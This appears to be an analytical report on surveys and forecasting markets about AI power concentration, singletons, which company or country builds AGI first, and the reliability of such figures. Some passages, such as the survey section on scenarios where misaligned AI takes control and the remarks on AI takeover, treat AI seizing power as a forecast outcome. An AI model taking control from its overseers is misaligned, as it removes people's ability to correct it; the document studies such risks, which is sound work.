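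The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. Individual answers varied much more than the medians. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or higher. Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds on a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

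Clarke and colleagues also report that the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. The mean for each scenario was between 15% and 18%, so these researchers attributed about a third of that risk to a single AI and two thirds to several AIs.

The condition excludes every future in which one actor dominates without an existential catastrophe. A company that ran the world economy, or a United States that no other country could resist, would count only if an existential catastrophe followed. Each answer is also a share of the total risk of catastrophe, so if that risk is 10%, an answer of 10% means a 1% chance overall.

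One scenario's share of the total risk can shrink because the estimate for another has risen. For example, a researcher might give a 4% chance of catastrophe from a single AI and 4% from all other AI scenarios, so the single AI accounts for half of the total. If she then reads about new dangers and raises the others to 16%, the single AI accounts for a fifth, although she still gives it 4%.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". Clarke and colleagues point out that they may have come to think another catastrophe would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

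The respondents also gave these estimates more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer companies were trying to build AGI. Their views on how many projects would remain competitive may well have changed since then.

### Harm from concentrated power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of harm over a fixed period. In a Delphi study, people answer a survey in several rounds, seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons before they revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so the results are probabilities, unlike the slider scores.

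One of the risks was "power centralization". On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. The average fell to 11% if they instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% included power centralization, the second-highest share. Random picks would have given a share of 12.5%.

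Saeri and colleagues define the risk as the concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", which leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Five rich companies could cause that as easily as one. Their threshold for catastrophic harm is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Since $100 billion is about 0.1% of annual world output, concentrated power could do that much damage without anyone coming close to world domination. An actor could also become dominant before 2030 but cause catastrophic harm only later, or never. The 18% measures how dangerous these experts consider concentrated power, and is weak evidence of how many actors they expect to hold it.

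One expert reasoned that the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which strengthens them further. Nearly 70% of the CFR respondents thought the leading AI companies would gain the most political leverage among non-state actors. Slightly over half expected the economic gains to go mainly to a few people in the most developed economies.

Brandt and Segal also asked which events would change the distribution of frontier AI. More than 60% of respondents thought that the nationalisation of a leading AI company would concentrate frontier AI among fewer actors, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread it. A binding international treaty was also expected to concentrate it by 43% of respondents, perhaps because they had in mind the arms control agreements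 that limited the number of nuclear powers.

The largest surveys of AI researchers have mostly produced forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey of 738 researchers.

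A forecast date doesn't indicate who will own the machines, and an earlier date could favour either a single winner or close rivals, as with Anthis's revisions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that Saeri and colleagues cite, produced an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which also doesn't measure the chance of dominance.

### Wording, non-response and rounding

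People who are unsure tend to spread their probability over the options they are shown. Clarke and colleagues offered six, so a respondent with no opinion might have given each a sixth, or about 17%. The mean answers for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. Individual answers varied too much for this tendency to fully explain those means, but the number of options may have affected them. If Clarke and colleagues had combined the two parts of Christiano's essay into one option, the single-AI scenario would probably have received a larger share.

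A scenario's label can also affect how respondents interpret it. Clarke and colleagues later thought that calling their first scenario "Superintelligence" had probably been a mistake, because Bostrom's book of that name describes many others. A respondent could have had one of those in mind instead.

The definition of a catastrophe probably has a larger effect. Saeri and colleagues used a threshold of $10 billion in losses in pilot tests, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the estimates for all 24 risks in their own study were at least 5%, even with efforts to reduce them. Some of the gap comes from who was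 asked, since Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk and the tournaments included forecasters with good track records. But the tournaments' death threshold was also 800 times as high as the study's, which would lower anyone's estimate.

Non-response skews a survey's results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Saeri and colleagues could track the invitations to 826 people, of whom 163, or 20%, completed the survey. Suppose those 163 gave power centralization an average 18% chance of catastrophic harm, and the other 663 would have said 5%. The average for all 826 would then have been under 8%. The effect would be smaller in the 2020 survey, which had a response rate of 56%. If its 75 respondents averaged 16% for the single-AI scenario and the other 60 people would have said 5%, the average for everyone would have been about 11%.

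Nobody knows how the people who did not respond would have answered, and some might have been more worried than those who did. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are more concerned than most experts. Brandt and Segal give no response rate for the CFR survey and describe its results as expert expectations rather than a representative sample.

Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one sort of researcher dominates the results. Within each group, though, the more worried or more enthusiastic people may still have been more likely to reply.

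Rounding affects low estimates the most. Rounding 1% up to 5% multiplies the estimate by five, while rounding 48% to 50% hardly changes it. In the 2020 survey, the quartiles for "Superintelligence" were exactly 5% and 20%, which suggests that people answered in round numbers. Kilian's respondents had to round even more, because they could only tick one of five boxes. One version of the questionnaire also defined "very unlikely" in two ways, as 5–20% in the instructions at the top and as 0–10% in a note further down. A respondent who gave concentrated AI a 15% chance would have ticked "very unlikely" under the first definition but a different box under the second.

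## Platform questions about a single dominant AI or company

Unlike surveys, which people usually answer once with no reward for being right, forecasting sites keep a question open for years, let people revise their answers, and reward accuracy once the outcome is clear. This works fairly well for questions that resolve within months, but the three questions most closely about dominance may not resolve for decades. Their latest figures range widely, from 5% for a dominant AI company and 33% for a singleton on Metaculus to 64% for a lone superintelligence on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

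### How opinions become one figure

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a probability, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The site combines the entries into a community prediction based on the median forecast, weighted by recency. In the formula Metaculus has used, each user's latest forecast gets a rank n, starting at 1 for the oldest, and a weight proportional to e^√n. With 59 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 800 times as much as the oldest, and the newest ten carry 54% of the weight.

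A median does not reflect how extreme the outlying answers are. By October 2024, 32 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). The median was 7% and the mean 14.1%. If everyone's forecast had equal weight, 28 people at 7% and four at 64% would produce both figures, and those four could have switched to 99% without changing the median. This protects the forecast from cranks, but it also limits the influence of the occasional person who knows something. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that users "can't size" their bets, so somebody bluffing about a topic counts as much as an expert on it.

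Users who forecast well earn points, medals and places on a leaderboard. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the scoring rule has to be chosen with care, using the example of a rule that scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes an event is 80% likely, she would expect 0.68 points for saying 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.80 for saying 100%, so she would expect a higher score by exaggerating. A "proper" scoring rule gives the best expected score to people who enter what they believe. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is one such rule.

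On Manifold, people buy Yes or No shares with a play currency called mana. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes, so a price of 0.64 mana corresponds to a probability of 64%. An automated market maker sells the shares and raises the price of Yes as people buy it. Anyone who thinks that price is too high can buy No, and can stake more if they are more confident.

### The singleton question

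The Metaculus question on singletons opened in November 2023. The criteria that Pfau quotes require the leading AI system to reach more than half of world output within five years of the first transformative AI.

This is a demanding test. An economy that grows by 20% a year, the low end of the range in the criteria, is about 2.5 times its original size after five years. Half of that is 1.24 times the original output, and growth has added 1.49 times the original output. Unless the AI system also took over work that people were already doing, it would have to account for about 84% of the growth, or about 68% if the economy grew by 30% a year. At the lower rate, a rival system that produced a fifth of the growth would be enough to make the answer No.

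It's also unclear how anyone would measure the share. One method is to count the output that would disappear without the AI, and another is to count what customers pay for it. The first would credit electricity with well over half of today's economy, and the second with only a few per cent of GDP. The first would probably also credit computers and road transport with more than half each, so several AI systems could pass the threshold at once. The second could give a small share to an AI that the whole world depended on, if competition had made it cheap.

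The judge would then have to decide what counts as one system. A company might run millions of copies of a model, in several versions, for customers who compete with each other. If those copies together produced 60% of world output, the answer could be Yes even if the company controlled none of its customers.

Other people who write AI questions have run into the same difficulty. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes many questions about how much work AI will automate, and notes that settling one of these might take a small research project. The list marks some questions as possibly unresolvable, calls the border between these and ordinary forecasting questions "fairly arbitrary", and suggests a "resolution council" to rule on the hard ones. A council would give an answer, but forecasters would then have to predict its judgement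 as well as what happens with AI.

Forecasters on the singleton question also have to assume a boom, with growth of 20–30%, that other Metaculus users don't expect soon after AGI. In 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, about a quarter to a third of that rate, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 3.4% to 11.6%. Only 35 people had answered, and a boom could come later, but these forecasts suggest that the 33% applies to a fairly unusual set of futures.

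The earliest figure for the Metaculus question is 45%, which Pfau gave in a comment on a post by Soto (2024), *The need for multi-agent experiments*. The comment probably dates from August 2024, since Soto published the post on the first of that month. Pfau thought the figure supported Soto's claim that nobody can yet rule out a multipolar outcome. The community prediction was 50% in both October 2024 and February 2025, and had dropped to 33% by November 2025.

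Five people could have caused that drop. The number of forecasters rose from 54 to 59, and if the five newcomers were the last to forecast, they held about 32% of the weight. A quarter of the earlier forecasts, by weight, were already at 17% or below. If all five newcomers had answered less than 17%, the median would have fallen to slightly above 17%, well below 33%. Earlier forecasters may have revised their forecasts too, but the fall is weak evidence that informed opinion has turned against a singleton.

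### The company question

Forecasts for a dominant company have been lower and steadier. The Metaculus community prediction was still 7% in December 2024, when the question had 54 forecasters and the middle half of their answers ran from 2% to 16%. It fell to 3% in July 2025, then rose to 6% that November, and was 5% in June 2026, with 78 forecasters. These probabilities are all small, but an estimate of expected harm would be more than twice as large at 7% as at 3%.

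Readers will disagree about what it means to "dominate the world economy". Some would call a company dominant if it earned a tenth of world output, which would make it far larger than any firm today, while others would require more than half. A company could also earn a modest share of output but decide who gets computing power, much as a central bank influences an economy without producing much of it.

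The question may also be scheduled to resolve too early. Its resolution date is 1 January 2036, so the five years after AGI will be over in time only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Metaculus's median date for AGI was November 2030 at one point in 2026 and December 2032 at another. The first date would leave a few weeks to spare, but with the second, the five years would end almost two years after the deadline, and Metaculus would have to postpone the resolution or close the question without an answer.

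### The Manifold market

In December 2025, Manifold's market on Anthis's statement, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, had 18 traders, who had traded a total of 321 mana since it opened. Manifold was offering new users 1,000 mana each, so a single newcomer could have bet about three times that total. The price, the number of traders and the total traded were the same as in April.

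The market's creator will settle it by personal judgement, guided by Anthis's clarifications. The creator wants the result to match what Anthis meant, even where the criteria are badly worded, so that Anthis would be comfortable betting at his own stated probability. But traders have to guess how two people would judge an event that may be decades away, and the market doesn't close until 2300. Anthis also held Yes shares when he explained the terms in the comments. This hardly matters with so little play money involved, but it would in a market with serious stakes.

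Pfau guessed that two-thirds of Manifold's AI questions are significantly ambiguous, twice the share he gave for Metaculus. He thinks many question writers are too inactive or lazy to deal with objections, and he suggested that Manifold let users vote on which questions are well defined.

| Question | Date | Figure | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 50% | 54 |
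| | February 2025 | 50% | 54 |
| | November 2025 | 33% | 59 |
| One company dominates the economy (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 7% | 32 |
| | December 2024 | 7% | 54 |
| | July 2025 | 3% | 58 |
| | November 2025 | 6% | 70 |
| | June 2026 | 5% | 78 |
| One superintelligence for long enough (Manifold) | April 2025 | 64% | 18 |
| | December 2025 | 64% | 18 |

### Why wrong prices can last

A market price is usually informative because people who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it, but this incentive weakens as settlement moves further away. If a trader thinks the Manifold statement is only 30% likely and the price is 64%, a No share costs her 0.36 mana and is worth 0.70 on average, an expected gain of 94%. That is about 4.9% a year if the market settles after 14 years, and about 0.24% a year if it settles in 2300. She could sell sooner if other traders moved the price her way, but in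 eight months nobody had. The creator of another market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, considered settlement in either 2050 or 2150 "too late for profit-seeking bets".

Metaculus users don't have to tie up any money, but they have little to gain either, since the prize pool for the series that includes the company question is $0. The singleton question is scheduled to resolve in 2050, but forecasting closes in January 2035. That is four years before the median date for transformative AI that Metaculus users gave in November 2025. If that date is right, nobody will be able to update a forecast after seeing transformative AI.

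A singleton might also eliminate the rewards for accurate forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give a singleton 40% and expect Metaculus to survive and settle the question in every multipolar future, but in only half of the futures with a singleton. Out of 100 futures, the question would then settle as Yes in 20 and No in 60, so she would maximize her expected score by entering 25% rather than the 40% she believes. Manifold traders face the same problem, since mana may be worthless after an AI takeover. Volunteers who care little about points in 2050 may still enter what they believe, so it's hard to say how much this lowers the figures in practice.

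Weak incentives can leave visible mistakes uncorrected for years. In a discussion under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one participant was puzzled that Metaculus forecast 11 years between the first weakly general AI and the first general AI, but only about ten months between the first general AI and superintelligence. Another replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice before, to no effect.

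A smaller gap remained in 2026. Adding the 28-month median wait for superintelligence to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Medians from separate questions needn't add up exactly, and 357 people forecast superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But on a busy market with an early settlement date, traders would probably have closed the gap for a profit.

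### The track record, and the case for asking anyway

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports an average score of 0.127 for the community prediction across all questions and times. A second aggregate, in which Metaculus gives more weight to users with better records, scored only slightly better, at 0.122.

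Forecasts tend to be less accurate the further they are from the outcome, though the decline is modest. When Metaculus' published record covered 1,710 resolved questions, the community prediction's average score (lower is better) was 0.092 at resolution, 0.127 six months earlier, 0.145 a year earlier and 0.133 three years earlier. The three-year score comes from just 57 questions, and only eight questions had forecasts from five years before. The three-year score may also overstate the forecasters' skill. If 16% of those 57 questions resolved Yes, someone who answered 16% to every one would have scored 0.134, about the same. The singleton question opened 26 years before its scheduled resolution, which is longer than Metaculus has existed, so the platform has no results showing how well its users forecast over such a period.

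Pfau bases the case for deferring to Metaculus on its track record, as he does for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the most relevant comparison he knew of, Metaculus scored better than superforecasters on AI questions. Metaculus has also been more accurate on average than Manifold on questions that both sites carried. A participant in the discussion about 80,000 Hours' advice objected that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for events with no base rate. Such evidence is indeed lacking, but the objection applies at least as much to the individual researchers and survey respondents, most of whom have no public forecasting record.

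The platforms also keep a dated history of their forecasts, which hardly any of the individual researchers do. The company question stayed between 3% and 7% for 20 months while the number of forecasters more than doubled, so the low figure is unlikely to reflect only the views of a few early users. It might still be wrong, but dozens of people who chose to answer the question think a dominant company is unlikely. The Manifold price provides much less information, since it would probably have been the same if the market had closed in April 2025.

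In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the staff member who announced the company question and its sister questions thought readers should basically defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics. On some long-term questions, he wanted them to examine the forecasters' reasoning before giving the figure much weight. He asked forecasters to explain their reasoning in comments, but few did so on the questions about dominance. The singleton question had three comments in November 2025, and the company question had one in June 2026.

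## Which organisation builds AGI first

Forecasters have more evidence when predicting which organisation will build AGI first, because most of the candidates already sell models that anyone can compare. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 33.1% chance of being first, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%.

These figures come from Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August 2025. In November, Metaculus users gave Alphabet a 35.2% chance of being first, OpenAI 21.5% and Anthropic 17.7%. Over the next seven months, Anthropic gained 8.7 percentage points and overtook OpenAI. About two of those points came from Alphabet and none from OpenAI. The rest came from the remaining options, whose combined share fell from 25.6% to 18.9%, so users became more confident that one of the three leading labs would be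 first.

Seventeen people joined the question in that time. If they were the last to forecast and Metaculus applied its usual recency weighting, their forecasts carried about two-thirds of the weight and could have produced the whole change without anyone else revising a forecast.

In the Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the favourite was instead OpenAI, grouped with Microsoft, at 31% in April 2025 and 29% in November. Over the same period Google rose from 20% to 24% and Anthropic fell from 16% to 12%. The total traded grew by only 1,134 mana between those dates, little more than Manifold gave each new user for free. One trader, who had bet against OpenAI, complained that people favoured it "for no reason at all" while Anthropic was hiring away its staff. Two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite, according to The Information, a technology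 news site.

| Question | Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | All others | Equivalent number of equal contenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* | April 2025 | 20% | 31% | 16% | 33% | 5.1 |
| *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* | November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 36% | 5.3 |
| First developer, Metaculus | November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 4.2 to 4.5 |
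| First developer, Metaculus | June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 4.1 to 4.2 |

### How open the race looks

The last column shows how evenly the forecasts spread the chances among the options. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the options' shares. Four companies with 25% each give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4, while a certain winner gives 1. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

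Forecasters in June 2026 saw the race as about as open as one between four equal rivals. The squares of the three leading shares and of "Other" (10.5%) add up to 0.237, and the two options that split the remaining 8.4% add between 0.004 and 0.007. Dividing 1 by the total gives the equivalent number of equal rivals, 4.1 or 4.2. If "Other" stands for many small contenders instead of one, the result rises to 4.3 or 4.4.

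The Manifold prices are more spread out, even though that market has a much earlier deadline, which should favour today's leaders. Some of the long shots may have been overpriced because betting against them paid so little. In November 2025, a No share on a government building AGI first cost 0.91 mana and would have returned just over 2% a year at best.

A pooled forecast can also make a race look more open than any single forecaster thinks it is. If a quarter of the forecasters were certain that Alphabet would build AGI first, a quarter Anthropic, a quarter OpenAI and a quarter xAI, the average would give each company a 25% chance, even though no forecaster held that view.

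### What counts as being first

The Manifold market defines human-level AGI as AI that can do almost all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a median professional in the field. In practice, it should match professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. It doesn't need a body or physical skills. If AI researchers widely agree that someone has achieved AGI, that overrides this test.

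Metaculus' main question on the date of general AI uses a different test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, which mirrors that question, requires a "single unified software system" that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges converse using text, images and audio, and try to tell the AI from a human. A company that ran hundreds of specialised programs might be able to replace most remote workers without having any single system that passed this test.

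The Manifold market also pays out on the first developer to *reveal* AGI, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. If one company built AGI on 1 March but kept it secret until June, and another built it on 1 April and demonstrated it two weeks later, the market would resolve to the second company.

Forecasters think it quite likely that the public won't learn of the first AGI until weeks after it comes online. *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, a question by the Metaculus user uganda, is about the length of this gap. In October 2025 the median forecast was 1,334 hours, about eight weeks, and the middle half ran from 11 days to nearly eight months. An earlier forecast put the chance of a gap longer than 10,000 hours, almost 14 months, at 16.8%.

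Some markets resolve based on whether a company announces AGI, because an announcement is easier to verify than a capability. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed a 73% chance that a company would officially say it had achieved AGI before 2031. A press release would be enough, but it has to use the term without qualification, so "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" wouldn't count. In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 14% each to announce AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind at 12%. Only 11 people had traded, so the two-point gap means little, but these prices differ greatly from the Metaculus forecast of who will build AGI. A company may announce early to impress investors, or stay quiet to avoid attention from regulators.

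If partners build AGI together, the winner on Manifold is the one that leads the core research, even if another company supplies the money and computers. If Meta bought Anthropic, for example, Anthropic would still win provided it led the work. If no partner clearly leads, the winner is whichever comes higher on the market's list, and OpenAI with Microsoft is at the top. The winner may not control the AGI, because a parent company could own an AGI that the market credits to its subsidiary.

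Another Manifold market shows how much an estimate can depend on how companies are grouped. In April 2026, traders on *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a* gave a 67% chance to companies that sell access to a model over an API, the interface through which other software uses it. The creator counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as such companies but excludes Tesla and Apple. Metaculus users gave the same three a combined 81% chance in June. Manifold traders may have doubted that model access is Google's primary product, given how much it earns from advertising.

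### If nobody builds AGI by the deadline

Voting on the Manifold market closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has achieved AGI by 2030, it resolves to whoever has made the most progress towards it. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075, so a company founded in the 2040s could still be the answer.

This fallback could easily decide the Manifold market, because the Metaculus median dates for general AI are all later than 2029. A trader might think there is a 30% chance of AGI by the deadline. If she gives OpenAI and Microsoft a 20% chance of winning if AGI arrives in time, and a 35% chance of being furthest ahead if it doesn't, she should value their shares at 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 35% = 30.5%, close to the actual price. Most of that value, 24.5 percentage points, comes from the fallback rather than from the chance that they build AGI first.

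The April 2025 prices also closely matched those in *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that its creator judges on the quality of the models available. In that market, OpenAI was at 32%, Google at 17% and Anthropic at 14%, compared with 31%, 20% and 16% for revealing AGI first. Traders seem to have assumed the current ranking would last, since the prices were similar even though one market's horizon was eight months and the other's was almost five years.

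### A company or a government

In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave an 87% chance that a group inside a for-profit corporation would develop the first AGI, and an 11% chance that a government project would. The first figure comes from *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) and was 90% in July 2025. Corporate and government ownership are separate questions, and both could resolve Yes if a company built AGI as part of a state programme.

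Companies have a smaller advantage in the forecast for transformative AI. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave a for-profit group a 76% chance, a government 15%, and non-profits and the open-source community 5% each. All the options add up to 106%, so scaling them to 100% gives companies about 72% and governments 14%. The advantage may be smaller because, if transformative AI comes years after AGI, governments will have had longer to take over the leading projects or build their own.

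Metaculus users also expect a large public effort before AGI arrives. Anthony (2020), in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, asked about a programme comparable to those that built the atomic bomb and put people on the Moon. In October 2025, the median forecast for its launch was November 2027. By mid-2026 it had moved to February 2028, still more than two years before the earliest Metaculus median for general AI.

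Someone could expect such a programme and still give a government project only an 11% chance of success if, for example, they thought the state would pay while companies did the work. The Manifold market's "government" option, which stood at 9% in both April and November 2025, excludes government-funded research carried out mainly by a private company. Under those rules, a company could win even if officials decided how to use its AGI. The chance that a government controls the first AGI may therefore be higher than 9% or 11%.

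### Why the winner may not dominate

The forecasts of 87% that a company builds AGI first and 5% that a company becomes dominant suggest that being first is usually not enough to dominate. In 100 futures with AGI, at least 82 of the 87 companies that built it first would not become dominant. If Alphabet, once first, were as likely to become dominant as any other company that came first, its chance of doing both would be just under 2%. These figures are rough because different people answered the two questions and the dominance forecast assumes that humanity survives.

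The spread of chances also doesn't measure how far ahead the winner will be. For example, four companies could each have a 25% chance of winning in two different kinds of race. In the first, all four are sure to finish within the same six months, each at a random moment, and the winner beats the runner-up by 1.2 months on average. In the second, each company is waiting for its own breakthrough, which takes four years on average but could come on any day, and the average lead is 16 months. A rival would have far more trouble recovering from the longer delay.

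Even a forecast that strongly favours one company is a poor guide to whether that company will dominate. If one company were reliably a week ahead of everyone else, forecasters should give it close to a 100% chance of building AGI first, even though its rivals would have AGI a week later.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Being first could matter because the winner can use its AGI to build better AI. Suppose AGI makes a company's research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival is two months behind. By the time the rival has AGI, the leader has done the equivalent of 20 months of work at the old pace, while the rival has done two. The rival then speeds up as well, but it is still two months behind, and each of those months now contains ten times as much progress. If research keeps accelerating as the AIs improve, the gap in capability keeps growing, and a company that was only slightly ahead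 when it built AGI could become impossible to catch.

This example assumes that research speeds up suddenly, and only for the winner. Models slightly short of AGI would probably speed up research too, and several companies would have them. If these models tripled the leader's research speed and doubled the rival's, the leader would gain only two extra months of work in two months, compared with 18 in the first case. Some experiments also need a lot of computing power, which cleverer researchers alone can't provide. A rival with more chips might therefore catch up, and a rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model.

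Forecasts of takeoff are too uncertain to show how much an organisation would gain by building AGI first. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence runs from 8.45 to 117 months, so a two-month lead could be almost a quarter of takeoff at the short end of that range or less than 2% at the long end.

Secrecy could add to the leader's advantage. If AI went from weak AGI to superintelligence in seven months and the leader hid its AGI for nearly eight, the leader could have superintelligence before outsiders knew that AGI existed. Forecasters put the chance of a takeoff at least that fast below one in four, and the chance of a secret lasting at least that long at about one in four. The chance of both is therefore below one in four. It would be below one in 16 if the two were independent, but they may not be, because a company in a very fast takeoff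 would have less time to be found out and more reason to stay quiet.

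## The United States or China first

Most of the companies that forecasters expect to build AGI first are American, so forecasts about companies also imply odds for countries. In August 2025, the 61 Metaculus users who had answered the question gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance of building AGI first, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The total for these three American-owned companies was 74%, and by June 2026 it had risen to 81%.

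Manifold traders gave a similar answer. In November 2025, the 60 people who had traded on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* put 81% on five American groups: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's companies. The other 20% or so was on unnamed companies, governments and academics. China's implied chance was therefore at most about one in five, and probably lower, since the unnamed groups could include American or European ones.

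Both totals include Google DeepMind as an American company because Alphabet owns it, although its headquarters are in London. Counting it as British would change the August 2025 forecast to 39% for the United States and 35% for the United Kingdom, with China's share part of the remaining 26%.

### Estimates that name a country

The most quoted estimate about China comes from Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who was then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. He gave it in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the panel discussed whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% or less, but reports disagree about what he was estimating:

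- The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* has under 20% for a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic.
- A press report quoted by OODA Loop names Google DeepMind and OpenAI instead, and adds that Lin called even this estimate "highly optimistic".
- Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) limits the estimate to overtaking the leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs".
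- Caixin Global (2026) has "only about 20%" for China producing a world-leading AI company.

The Business Today version is the broadest, because it also counts a Chinese company overtaking its rivals by improving on their methods. None of the versions mentions AGI. Lin's period ends between early 2029 and early 2031, and the earliest Metaculus median for the first general AI, November 2030, falls within that range. If AGI arrives before his period ends and the leading company builds it, his estimate implies that China has roughly a 20% chance or less of being first. Lin had left Alibaba by March.

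Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was much more optimistic on the same panel but gave no number. He expects Chinese teams to catch up fast once someone has shown that an approach works, as Chinese firms did with electric cars.

On the research organisation RAND's forecasting site, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks who will train a model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027. The largest known model when the question opened, xAI's Grok 4, had used about half that. In December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was an 81% chance that a US entity would train such a model in time and a 55% chance that a non-US one would.

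Both can happen, so the two figures don't have to add up to 100%. They imply a 36% to 55% chance that both happen, and at most a 19% chance that only a non-US entity gets there. The forecasters evidently thought that somebody outside the United States would be close behind, though "non-US" covers Europe and the Gulf states as well as China. They also weren't asked who would get there first.

Manifold's market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* had the United States at 38%, China at 22%, Singapore at 6% and the United Kingdom at 5% in November 2025, with 24 traders. The winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter because of AI, which is about 6.8% growth in three months. A small country could reach that with a few very large projects, which may be why Singapore was ahead of the United Kingdom.

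A Manifold market on whether China or the United States will announce AGI "first" stood at 60%. It settles as Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so the price doesn't indicate which country is more likely to be first. Only three people had traded in it.

People have bet money on a related question, whether a Chinese model will top the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. In May 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* showed an 8% chance. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* showed a similar contract on the exchange Kalshi at 12% in June. The 2025 edition, in Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?*, had traded at 2 cents on the dollar, or about 2%. The higher prices in 2026 may not reflect Chinese progress, because such contracts get cheaper as their deadline approaches.

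These low prices also cover only a few months. If a Chinese model had an 8% chance of topping the leaderboard in each period of seven and a half months, the chance of this happening at least once in five years would be about 49%. But a model can top the leaderboard for a week without being close to AGI.

| Source | Date | Event | United States | China | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Builds AGI first (added up from companies) | 74% or more | 26% or less | 61 |
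| *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* | November 2025 | Reveals AGI first (added up from companies) | 81% or more | About 20% or less | 60 |
| Manifold | November 2025 | First economy to grow by 30% a year because of AI | 38% | 22% | 24 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | Trains a model with 10²⁷ operations before June 2027 | 81% | 55% for all non-US entities | – |
| Lin, in The Decoder | January 2026 | Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | – | Under 20% | 1 |
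| Polymarket Explorer | May 2026 | Chinese model tops the leaderboard by the end of 2026 | – | 8% | 195 by June |
| Solflare | June 2026 | Chinese model tops the leaderboard before 2027 | – | 12% | – |

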